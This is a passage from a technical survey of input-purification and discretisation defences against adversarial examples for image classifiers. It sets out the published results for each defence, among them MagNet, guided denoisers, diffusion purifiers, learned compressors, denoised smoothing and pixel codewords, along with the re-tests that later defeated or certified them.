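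They suggest that an autoencoder has more blind spots because its training takes no account of the classification task. An autoencoder trained on ordinary Gaussian noise had the same weakness. They proposed dropping the autoencoder and penalising the classifier's own layers for being sensitive to small changes. This increased the distortion an attacker needed by 8% to 27% over the undefended networks, which is a small gain.

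### MagNet and the attacker's own copy

Meng and Chen (2017) accepted that a white-box attacker would probably defeat their defence, *MagNet*, so they tried to keep the autoencoder's parameters secret. Its detectors reject an input if, for example, an autoencoder reconstructs it badly, and a second autoencoder, the reformer, cleans up whatever the detectors let through. They trained the detectors and the reformer on ordinary images, without adversarial examples.

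MagNet reduced clean accuracy slightly on MNIST, from 99.4% to 99.1%, and more on CIFAR-10, from 90.6% to 86.8%. When the attacker ran the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack on the classifier alone, the undefended accuracy was 0%, while MagNet scored 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10, counting rejected adversarial examples as successes. Some of the other attacks were too weak to reveal much about the defence. One attack on MNIST had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005, at which the undefended network still had an accuracy of 96.8%.

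Meng and Chen also considered an attacker who knows how the defence works but not its parameters. They trained eight reformers, with a penalty for resembling one another, and picked one at random for each test. Accuracy was essentially 0% when the attacker had computed the adversarial examples on the same reformer, and above 90% when the attacker had used a different one. A random choice gave about 81%, as expected if the attacker guesses correctly one time in eight.

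However, nothing forces the attacker to bet on one reformer. In their reply, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for one image that would fool all of them. They minimised

$$\|x'-x\|^2 + c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big),$$

where the Rⱼ are the attacker's reformers and ℓ is a penalty that shrinks as the classifier moves towards the attacker's chosen label. The last sum penalises any detector score Dⱼ above its threshold τⱼ. They set these thresholds more strictly than the real defender would, to leave a safety margin.

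The resulting images fooled a separately trained MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The attacker had to make larger changes, whose average ℓ2 length rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner did not tune their attack, so the increases needed may be smaller. MagNet therefore added some robustness, but keeping its parameters secret did not prevent the attack.

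*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that an attacker can defeat MagNet even without knowing it is there, by computing attacks on the undefended classifier that keep the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute pixel changes) small. The original Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack still fails in that setting. MagNet's earlier good results had therefore depended as much on the choice of attack as on the attacker's ignorance of the defence.

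Carlini and Wagner broke a similar defence, APE-GAN, which uses a generative network to make adversarial images look normal again. They ran their usual attack through the generator and the classifier together, and it succeeded every time. With the defence in place, the average change to the image rose from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10, but only from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST. They also found that the generator moved the attacked images about 35% further from the originals, so a purifier, like kernel PCA's pre-image step, can magnify a change that it should remove.

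### The guided denoiser

Photographs are harder to reconstruct than digits. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found that an ordinary autoencoder lost so much detail from ImageNet images that clean accuracy fell from 76.7% to 58.3%. They replaced it with a U-Net, which has extra connections that carry fine detail around the compression step, and clean accuracy rose to 75.3%.

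But the U-Net did little against attacks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, its accuracy was only 20.0% on adversarial images computed for the undefended classifier. The ordinary autoencoder scored 51.4% on the same images, although its outputs were further from the clean originals. Liao and colleagues found that the small change left by the U-Net grew through the classifier's layers until it was almost as large as it would have been without denoising.

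They therefore stopped comparing pixels. Their guided denoiser learns from pairs of clean and adversarial images and minimises

$$\big\|f_l(D(x'))-f_l(x)\big\|_1,$$

where x′ is the adversarial version of x and f_l is the output of one of the classifier's last layers. The denoiser no longer has to restore the image as long as the classifier responds to it as it would to the original. With this loss, clean accuracy was 76.2%, and accuracy on the adversarial images was 75.2% at 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255. The denoised images actually contained more pixel noise than the adversarial ones, so the denoiser was partly adding changes of its own that helped the classifier.

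The method then won a public contest that Google Brain ran at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017 (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). Each defence faced all 156 of the teams' attacks. Liao and colleagues came first of 107 teams with a score of 0.953, and the runner-up scored 0.924. The attackers did not know which defence they would face.

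Liao and colleagues called some of their tests white-box, but acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word, since the attacks targeted only the classifier. As mentioned earlier, Uesato and colleagues cut this defence's accuracy from 75% to 0%. They used a stronger attack, PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, with a budget of 2/255. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, also reduced its accuracy to 0% using unmodified PGD at 4/255, and could make the system give any label they chose.

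Liao and colleagues defend their test by arguing that white-box attacks are unlikely in practice. Athalye and Carlini reply that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present and try to get round it. The reply is persuasive, because the MagNet attack needed only a copy of the defence that the attackers made themselves, and Liao and colleagues' trained denoiser was available for download.

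### Purifiers that search for a cleaner image

Some purifiers run an optimisation on each input instead of a single pass through an autoencoder. PixelDefend, which Song and colleagues proposed in 2017, searches near the input for an image to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. Its long search makes gradients vanish. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy under a transfer attack and about 10% when they attacked the whole system with SPSA, a gradient-free method.

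Kalaria and colleagues concede that an attacker can easily defeat a denoising autoencoder used directly. They instead adjust the input in small steps to reduce its reconstruction error, ‖x − D(x)‖². On MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, this raised accuracy under PGD from 91.2% to 95.1%, but the attacker had targeted only the classifier. They call the procedure non-differentiable, although an attacker can approximate its gradient by treating the procedure as if it returned its input unchanged. They also report that it withstood their own adaptive attack, but most of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also withstood adaptive attacks by their own developers.

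The table pairs the main defences with their re-tests. MagNet's scores count rejections as successes.

| Defence | Data | Clean accuracy without and with defence | Attack ignores defence | Attack targets defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, convolutional network | MNIST | 99.1%, 98.9% | 97.4% | about 1% or less, with changes 60% smaller |
| MagNet | MNIST | 99.4%, 99.1% | 99.5% | about 1%, average ℓ2 change 2.25 |
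| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.6%, 86.8% | 93.7% | 0%, average ℓ2 change 0.45 |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet | 76.7%, 76.2% | 75% at 2/255 | 0% at 2/255 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | not given | 75% at 8/255 | about 10% at 8/255 |

### Training the autoencoder against the attacker

The guided denoiser learned from a fixed collection of adversarial images. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, generated new ones throughout training, by attacking the autoencoder and classifier together. They kept the classifier f fixed and chose the autoencoder's parameters φ to solve

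$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(D_\phi(x+\delta)),y\big)+\lambda\,d\big(D_\phi(x),x\big)\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training, except that only the front part of the network learns. The second penalises changes to clean images.

These are the white-box results on MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for PGD:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
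|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser | 98.3% | 1.3% |
| Adversarially trained autoencoder | 99.1% | 94.8% |
| Adversarially trained classifier, no autoencoder | 99.5% | 97.2% |

The gain comes from adversarial training. A denoiser trained without it was almost useless, and an adversarially trained classifier with no autoencoder did slightly better than the adversarially trained autoencoder. The ranking was the same on CIFAR-10. Under a single-step attack at 8/255, accuracy was 18.1% for the guided denoiser, 50.8% for the adversarially trained autoencoder and 52.1% for the adversarially trained classifier. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.2% to 63.5% with the autoencoder and to 71.1% with the adversarially trained classifier.

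Li and colleagues also report 82.7% accuracy on MNIST under the Carlini-Wagner attack and take this as evidence of ℓ2 robustness. But as they describe it, the attack has no limit on how much the image can change, so the figure more likely means that the attack often failed.

The autoencoder's advantage is that it can be reused with other classifiers. Li and colleagues moved theirs to three other convolutional networks without retraining, and accuracy under white-box PGD was still 88% to 91%. With a fully connected network, accuracy was 72%, and training the autoencoder with three classifiers at once raised that to 85%. Since adversarial training typically takes 10 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training, an owner of many similar classifiers could save a lot of computation by doing it once. In *ZeroPur*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe a later framework, AToP, that applies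 the same idea to generative purifiers.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To purify an image, the defender first adds a moderate amount of noise,

$$x_t=\sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\;n,$$

where a lies between 0 and 1, and then lets the model remove it. The hope is that the added noise drowns out the attacker's change and that the model then rebuilds a natural image.

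Nie, Guo and colleagues proposed using diffusion models to purify adversarial inputs in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). They reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which would have rivalled the best adversarially trained models of the time. Lee and Kim re-tested the defence in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). They computed gradients directly through the purification steps, averaged them over several random runs, and measured a robust accuracy of about 47%.

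*Keep It Real* reports that the same re-test gave 38.7% on ImageNet at 4/255. Lee and Kim's own improved purifier reached 42.2%, but they tested it only with the attack that had broken its predecessor. Räber, Aczel and colleagues therefore attacked it again for *Keep It Real*, at 8/255.

They first trained a U-Net to imitate the purifier and used the U-Net's gradients for the attack. This failed, leaving accuracy at 69%, compared with 68% on clean images. That result alone would have made the purifier look extremely robust. They then ran 100 steps of PGD with averaged gradients on a weaker version with only nine diffusion steps, starting from 64 images that the system classified correctly. Accuracy on these fell to about 28%, which corresponds to about 20% overall when images that the system gets wrong without an attack are included.

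The sample is small because the attack is slow. Two A100 graphics processors ran for two days, each processing 16 images per day. The computation required may deter some attackers, but it also means that published accuracies for these purifiers probably come from attacks that stopped too early.

Randomness also complicates the measurement. The purifier returns a different image each time, so the same input can be classified correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. In the test by Räber and colleagues, only 14% of the 64 images were classified correctly at every step of the attack. This helps an attacker who can resubmit an image, because a system that labels an input correctly 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of doing so ten times in a row. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu therefore argue in *DiffBreak* that evaluations based on a single purification overstate robustness. Taking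 a vote over several purified copies helps, but they report an attack that defeats the vote too.

### Compression and realistic reconstructions

Learned image compressors are autoencoders that are also trained to store the image in few bits. Some are trained only to keep the output close to the original. Others are also trained for realism, meaning that their outputs as a group should be hard to distinguish from natural images. If compression discards the exact texture of some leaves, a realistic compressor generates plausible leaves instead of a blur.

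Räber and colleagues tested such compressors as purifiers for ImageNet and found that those producing realistic images were harder to attack. The compressor CRDR gives the cleanest comparison because its realism setting can be adjusted while the rest of the model stays the same. The table shows accuracy under white-box PGD.

| CRDR setting | Clean | 4/255, 10 steps | 4/255, 400 steps | 8/255, 10 steps | 8/255, 400 steps |
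|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low realism | 46.1% | 16.2% | 7.7% | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| High realism | 62.0% | 36.1% | 19.2% | 24.4% | 6.5% |

A second adjustable compressor, MRIC, showed a similar gap at 4/255, with 26.7% at low realism and 39.0% at high realism after ten steps.

They offer two explanations. Unrealistic reconstructions contain artefacts that were absent from the classifier's training data, and classifiers are unreliable on unfamiliar images. Realistic reconstructions avoid these artefacts, and their invented detail may also hide what remains of the attacker's change.

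The high-realism system is also 16 points more accurate on clean images, which explains part of the gap but not all of it. After 400 attack steps at 4/255, it still correctly classified 31% of the images it had classified correctly without the attack, compared with 17% for the low-realism system.

It is less clear whether realism also makes gradients less useful. Räber and colleagues argue that it does not, because the loss surface was about equally rough at both settings. However, both surfaces were about six times as rough as the undefended classifier's. They also found that attacks on the high-realism setting worked better with gradients computed at a lower setting, which cut accuracy at 8/255 from 23.9% to 21.2%. This suggests some gradient masking, at least at the highest setting.

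The number of attack steps matters even more. Most of their comparisons used ten steps, and increasing this to 400 cut the high-realism accuracy at 8/255 by almost three quarters. They did not test diffusion-based compressors, which produce the most realistic images, or repeat the experiments with different random seeds.

Adversarial training remains far ahead. The 11 adversarially trained ImageNet models in the same study had accuracies of 58% to 71% at 4/255. Putting CRDR in front of them lowered each model's accuracy by 4 to 6 points.

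### Denoised smoothing, where the denoiser earns a certificate

A denoiser can also form part of a defence with a proof. In randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies mentioned earlier, each copy gets fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that if the winning label has a probability of at least p on a noisy copy, with p above one half, no change of ℓ2 length below

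$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.13 for p = 0.6, 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99.

The proof works because the attacker can only shift the centre of the noise. The two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original and one around the altered input, overlap heavily if the shift is small compared with σ. In the worst case, a shift of length s lowers the winning label's probability from p to

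$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-s/\sigma\big).$$

If a classifier returns a label with probability p = 0.9 under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, shifting the input by a Euclidean distance of 0.5 can lower that probability to no less than 0.61, so the label remains the most likely. This bound holds for any classifier and doesn't depend on gradients, so it applies even if the attacker knows every parameter.

A high p is hard to get because ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The method adds noise to each copy, denoises it and then classifies it. The formula for the radius stays the same because the denoiser and the classifier together are also a classifier. The denoiser here removes random noise, as it was trained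 to do, and the vote provides the defence against the attacker.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a radius at least as large as the budget. These are ImageNet results at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5:

| System | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Existing classifier with smoothing, no denoiser | 4% |
| Existing classifier with a trained denoiser | 33% |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 49% |
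| Large classifier with a diffusion model as denoiser | 71% |

The last figure comes from *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022). Some of the improvement is due to the much stronger classifier, so the table does not isolate the effect of a better denoiser.

These accuracies are lower bounds, unlike those from attack experiments, but the certified budget is small. A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 6.1, about twelve times the certified budget. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. To certify that length, a system with σ = 0.5 would have to label 99.975% of the noisy copies correctly.

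The vote also takes a lot of computation. Nobody knows p exactly, so the defender estimates a safe lower limit from n noisy copies, and a larger radius requires more copies. The table assumes that all the copies receive the same label, that the defender accepts a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, and that σ = 0.5. It also assumes 20 milliseconds per copy, about what CRDR and a standard classifier took per image in the tests by Räber and colleagues.

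| Noisy copies | Largest radius | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 2 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 20 seconds |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 3 minutes |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 33 minutes |

A full diffusion purifier would be too slow. Lee and Kim's takes over 36 seconds per image, so 100,000 copies would take about 42 days. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by using the diffusion model to remove all the noise in a single step.

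## Attack experiments on clustering and discretisation

Discretisation replaces each pixel with the nearest codeword, so it needs no neural network of its own. Attackers can easily bypass it on photographs, but some of its protection is provable on handwritten digits. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, traced the difference to how pixel values cluster.

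### Choosing the codewords

The simplest codewords are evenly spaced. With k of them on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel x becomes

$$T(x) = \frac{\lfloor (k-1)\,x + 0.5 \rfloor}{k-1}.$$

For k = 2, the codewords are 0 and 1, and the boundary is at 0.5. A pixel of 0.9 becomes 1. If an attacker lowers it by 0.3 to 0.6, it still becomes 1, and the change disappears. A pixel of 0.55 also becomes 1, but if the attacker lowers it by only 0.06 to 0.49, it becomes 0. The classifier then receives a change of 1, about 17 times as large as the one the attacker made. Whether discretisation removes or enlarges a perturbation therefore depends on how many pixels lie near a boundary. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) likewise warns that a badly built transformation of this kind may enlarge the perturbation.

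Evenly spaced codewords can also destroy the information the classifier needs. Chen and colleagues give the example of single-pixel images, with one class near 0.6 and the other near 1. Codewords at 0 and 1 map both classes to 1, whereas codewords at 0.6 and 1 keep them apart despite any change smaller than about 0.2.

A defender can find better codewords by clustering the pixels of the training images. The k-means algorithm assigns each pixel to its nearest codeword, moves each codeword to the average of its pixels, and repeats. The k-medoids algorithm only uses values that occur in the data as codewords, and swaps one codeword for another value whenever that reduces the total distance from the pixels to their codewords. Chen and colleagues got worse results from k-means than from k-medoids, because k-means is sensitive to outliers.

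They also designed a density-based method. It takes the most common pixel value as the first codeword, deletes every pixel within distance r of it, takes the most common remaining value as the second, and continues until it has k codewords. This keeps the codewords at least r apart, which neither k-means nor k-medoids guarantees.

### Feature squeezing and its re-test

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed reducing an image's bit depth by rounding its pixel values to fewer levels. An ordinary greyscale image uses 8 bits per pixel, or 256 levels, and reducing it to 1 bit leaves only black and white. They also tried a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. They used both methods mainly in a detector that rejects an image if squeezing changes the classifier's output too much. The detector caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST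 and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false alarms. The attackers did not know about the defence, and Xu and colleagues acknowledged that adaptive attacks needed more study.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked classifiers that round pixel values to fewer bits. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they ran their optimiser on the classifier without it and checked after each step whether the rounded image also fooled the classifier. They restarted from several random points and kept the smallest successful change. The attack worked on every image they tried, with pixels rounded to 1 bit on MNIST and 3 bits on CIFAR-10.

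Rounding forced the attacker to make larger changes. Their average ℓ2 length rose from 1.38 to 3.86 on MNIST and from 0.214 to 0.945 on CIFAR-10. Rounding to 4 or more bits on MNIST produced no clear increase. The median filter did not help at the recommended sizes, and a 5 by 5 filter made MNIST digits easier to attack.

The CIFAR-10 increase is probably an overestimate. He and colleagues also attacked the full detector, which combines rounding with the median filter, and needed an average change of only 0.601. An image that gets past the detector must receive similar class probabilities with and without rounding, so it should nearly always fool the rounding defence too. The attack on rounding alone therefore missed smaller changes that would have worked. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) also got past the detector on both datasets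 by running existing attacks at stronger settings.

### Thermometer encoding and its re-test

Thermometer encoding, which Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed in 2018, also rounds each pixel but writes the result as a row of ones followed by zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They wanted to stop networks from responding to pixels in a nearly linear way, which Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

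Buckman and colleagues built an attack for their thermometer encoding and used it to test the defence on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 50% with the encoding alone and 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues then replaced the jumps in the encoding with ramps when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 0% with the encoding alone and to 30% with adversarial training.

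An adversarially trained network without the encoding had an accuracy of 47% at the same budget, so the encoding made adversarial training less effective. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack that the designers used during training, since the network had learned to resist only that attack. The original results had already hinted at a problem, because adversarial images transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

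### Digits and photographs

Both defences used codewords chosen without using the data, so Chen and colleagues tested whether learned codewords would do better. They attacked each system with PGD, replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The table gives their results for k-medoids codewords placed in front of an existing classifier. They used two codewords each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and 300 for the colour datasets.

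| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Classifier's training | Clean accuracy without and with codewords | Accuracy under attack without and with codewords |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | ordinary | 99.17%, 98.81% | 0%, 75.43% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | adversarial | 98.40%, 98.17% | 92.72%, 97.20% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 91.18%, 82.45% | 0%, 48.44% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | adversarial | 86.26%, 84.84% | 71.53%, 73.63% |
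| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ordinary | 95.01%, 92.73% | 4.20%, 8.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 87.25%, 86.97% | 45.50%, 46.68% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | ordinary | 94.50%, 92.30% | 27.50%, 33.80% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | adversarial | 96.40%, 94.90% | 5.20%, 12.20% |

The codewords helped a lot on digits and somewhat less on clothing, where they also lowered the ordinary network's clean accuracy by almost nine percentage points. On CIFAR-10 they made little difference, even when the attack could change each pixel by at most two brightness levels. The ImageNet figures for the ordinary network overstate its robustness, with or without codewords, because that attack took only a single step.

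On CIFAR-10, using fewer codewords makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. With two levels per colour channel and a network retrained on the rounded images, accuracy was 80.38% on clean images and 46.44% under adversarial changes of up to 2/255. The adversarially trained network in the table does about as well against changes four times as large, and its clean accuracy is almost seven points higher.

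### When discretisation provably works

Chen and colleagues also describe an idealised kind of image for which the defence works. Every pixel starts as one of a few true codewords, all at least Γ apart, and then receives noise of size at most Γ/8. Small noise values are the most likely, so the true codewords are the most common pixel values. With enough training data, the density method therefore finds each codeword to within a small error ν. The theorem requires Γ to be more than 16ν.

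Suppose an attacker changes each pixel by at most 5ν. The pixel's distance from the codeword the defender found for it is then at most

$$\frac{\Gamma}{8} + 5\nu + \nu < \frac{\Gamma}{8} + \frac{6\,\Gamma}{16} = \frac{\Gamma}{2}.$$

Any other codeword is more than Γ/2 away, so the pixel maps to the right one. For example, if Γ = 1 and ν = 0.05, the attacker can change pixels by 0.25 without switching any of them to a different codeword. The classifier must still tolerate codewords that are off by up to 0.05, but the attacker cannot control that error.

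Chen and colleagues describe this as a fivefold boost in robustness, because a classifier that tolerates errors of ν becomes robust to attacks of 5ν. The factor of five is an artefact of the proof. If the defender finds the codewords to within 0.01 and Γ is still 1, the same argument gives robustness to any change below 0.365, about 36 times the error. The protection comes from the gap between clusters, as in the two-cluster theorem for spectral features, but here the clusters are of pixel values rather than whole images.

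MNIST comes close to this ideal because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. The exceptions are mainly the grey edges of pen strokes. By Chen and colleagues' measure, an attacker can switch about 47 of the 784 pixels in the median digit.

CIFAR-10 has no such gaps. Its training images contain about four million different colours, and Chen and colleagues saw no separate clusters when they plotted a sample. The colours are densest along the line of greys from black to white, so the density method picks codewords along that line, and these represent strong colours badly.

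A rough calculation shows why 300 codewords are too many for robustness. If they were spread evenly through the cube of 256 × 256 × 256 possible colours, each would cover a smaller cube about 38 brightness steps wide. A colour is safe from a change of 8 steps only if it lies at least 8 steps from every face of its small cube. Only a fifth of the volume does, so the attacker could move about 80% of evenly spread colours to a different codeword. With fewer codewords, more colours would be safe, but more of the image would be lost.

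Chen and colleagues add that ordinary networks have adversarial examples very close to almost every image, so if an attacker can reach a huge number of different rounded images, at least one will probably fool the network. They count 300²⁷⁶ possible rounded images for the median CIFAR-10 image.

### A certificate for each image

Rounding turns the attacker's endless choice of images into a finite list, and for some digits a computer can check the whole list. Let c* be the codeword nearest to a pixel x. A change of at most ε can only send the pixel to a codeword in the set

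$$C(x) = \{\,c : |x-c| \le |x-c^*| + 2\varepsilon\,\}.$$

The factor of 2 arises because the attacker can move the pixel ε further from c* and ε closer to another codeword. With codewords 0 and 1 and ε = 0.3, a pixel of 0.9 can only round to 1, because its distance from 0 is 0.9 and the limit is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. Any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 can round to either. If an image has u such pixels, the attacker can produce at most 2ᵘ rounded images. If the classifier labels all of them correctly, no attack within ε can succeed.

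Chen and colleagues applied this check to the 10,000 MNIST test digits, using an adversarially trained classifier that takes the codeword images as input. They gave up on an image if its list exceeded a limit, which ranged from 2²⁵ (about 34 million) to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

| ℓ∞ budget | Certified | Too many images to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 29.18% |
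| 0.20 | 24.96% | 74.38% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 95.67% |

At a budget of 0.1 the certificate is excellent. Chen and colleagues compare it with 94.18% for the best earlier method they knew of, which was far more complicated. At 0.3, the budget used in the attack experiments, the list is nearly always too long. Based on these experiments, the system's robust accuracy at that budget could be anywhere between 4.31% and about 97%.

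### A stronger attack on the digit results

In *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020) re-tested fixed codewords at the 0.3 budget. They trained their own MNIST networks and used the codeword settings and the attack that Chen and colleagues had recommended. They then tried Square Attack on 500 images. This attack is a random search that uses the classifier's output scores but not its gradients.

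An ordinary network retrained on black-and-white digits had an accuracy of 79.79% under PGD and 1.6% under Square Attack. On clothing, the figures were 47.63% and 7.2%. Nearly all the apparent robustness of the retrained networks came from PGD following misleading gradients. Chen and colleagues had reported 80.66% for their own retrained digit network, and that figure is probably just as unreliable.

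Networks that had not been retrained were much more accurate under attack. With codewords in front of an ordinary digit network, accuracy was 77.37% under PGD and 78.0% under Square Attack. An adversarially trained network scored 83.8% under Square Attack without codewords and 87.0% with them. This three-point gap is half the gap under PGD and could be partly due to chance, since the test used 500 images.

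### Adding noise before rounding

Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, tried to fix the weakness at the boundary between codewords by adding Gaussian noise to every pixel before replacing it with the nearest codeword. A pixel near the boundary then goes to either side at random, and a small change by the attacker only alters the probability of each outcome.

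Their theory asks how well anyone could tell the processed original from the processed adversarial image. It measures this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two random processes produce the same results equally often. Call the classifier's margin the probability of the correct label minus that of its closest rival. The attack cannot change the most likely label if

$$D < \tfrac12\,(\text{margin})^2.$$

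The margin is at most 1, so D must be below 0.5. With noise alone, D can be as high as nε²/(2σ²) for a grey image of n pixels, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For an MNIST digit with ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.15, this is 174, far too large to be useful.

Rounding brings D down sharply for pixels close to a codeword. Take a black pixel and fixed codewords at 0 and 1. The noise turns it white only 0.04% of the time, and if the attacker raises the pixel by 0.1, this becomes 0.4%. The two cases are so hard to tell apart that the pixel adds only 0.0025 to D, against 0.22 without rounding. A pixel of 0.5 adds 0.14, so this bound also depends on how well the pixels cluster. (If the defender picks the codewords from the image itself, the bound has another term, since the attacker can influence the choice.)

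Even if all 784 pixels were black, D would be 1.9. Zhang and Liang therefore shrink the digit before processing it, to about 7 by 7 pixels at this budget. If all 49 pixels were black or white, D would be 0.12, and the certificate would hold for any margin above 0.49. With shrinking, their certified accuracy on MNIST was higher than an undefended network's accuracy under attack at every budget. Photographs have far too many pixels for this approach, and on ImageNet the certificate covered only changes smaller than a tenth of a brightness step.

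In attack experiments the defence did much better. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, it raised an ordinary network's accuracy under PGD from 12.0% to 94.4%. For 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Zhang and Liang chose five codewords from each image and measured these accuracies under white-box PGD:

| Defence | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Rounding to 2 bits per channel | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
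| Noise alone | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise, then nearest codeword | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| Noise, then a weighted average of codewords | 60.7% | 48.3% | 28.3% |
| The same average, adversarially trained classifier | 62.9% | 54.2% | 39.5% |

Noise accounts for nearly all the gain at the smallest budget, and the codewords matter more at larger ones. Choosing codewords separately for each image also helped. When Zhang and Liang used eight fixed colours instead, accuracy at 4/255 fell to 15.9%.

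They attacked the defence carefully, averaging the gradient over 100 random draws at each step. For the nearest-codeword version, they computed adversarial examples on the weighted-average version, which is smooth, and transferred them. This can be weaker than an attack that uses the real defence in the forward pass, but attacking the weighted-average version directly left almost the same accuracy. A bigger concern is that PGD took only ten steps, which was far too few against the image compressors that Räber and colleagues tested.

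The defence also makes the classifier less accurate on clean inputs. In a separate test with half as much noise and ten codewords, accuracy fell from 97.1% to 88.6%. The settings in the table discard more information and probably reduce accuracy more.

### Codewords chosen for each image

Feng and colleagues observe that a single picture may have well-separated colours even if the whole dataset does not. For example, a stop sign is mostly red and white.

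They prove that this can help, using a version of MNIST in which each digit has two shades of grey at least w brightness steps apart. The defender takes the darkest and lightest pixels of each image as its codewords and puts the boundary halfway between them, so each shade starts at least w/2 from the boundary. An attacker with a budget below w/4 can move the pixel and the boundary towards each other by less than w/4 each, so the pixel never crosses. With shades of 100 and 180, any change of less than 20 steps is harmless.

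Fixed codewords offer no such guarantee. With codewords 0 and 255, shade 127 becomes black and shade 128 becomes white. If a digit is drawn in shade 127, the attacker can scramble it by adding 1 to some of its pixels.

For real photographs, Feng and colleagues run k-means on a small copy of each image, then drop codewords until the rest are at least three times the budget apart. Because the attacker can influence the choice of codewords, the method first blurs the image, with less blur near strong edges. The table shows results for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on RESISC45, a set of aerial and satellite photographs. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. The ℓ2 budget is the ℓ2 norm of a change of 8/255 to every value, so it allows every change the ℓ∞ budget allows and more.

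| Data | Defence | Clean | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial training only | 85.43% | 20.15% | 51.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | with fixed codewords | 84.73% | 26.42% | 52.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | with codewords per image | 85.27% | 29.45% | 50.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | with blur and codewords per image | 84.52% | 38.46% | 51.97% |
| RESISC45 | adversarial training only | 82.00% | 12.09% | 43.89% |
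| RESISC45 | with fixed codewords | 81.89% | 16.36% | 46.27% |
| RESISC45 | with codewords per image | 83.44% | 30.80% | 45.24% |
| RESISC45 | with blur and codewords per image | 88.24% | 52.44% | 53.33% |

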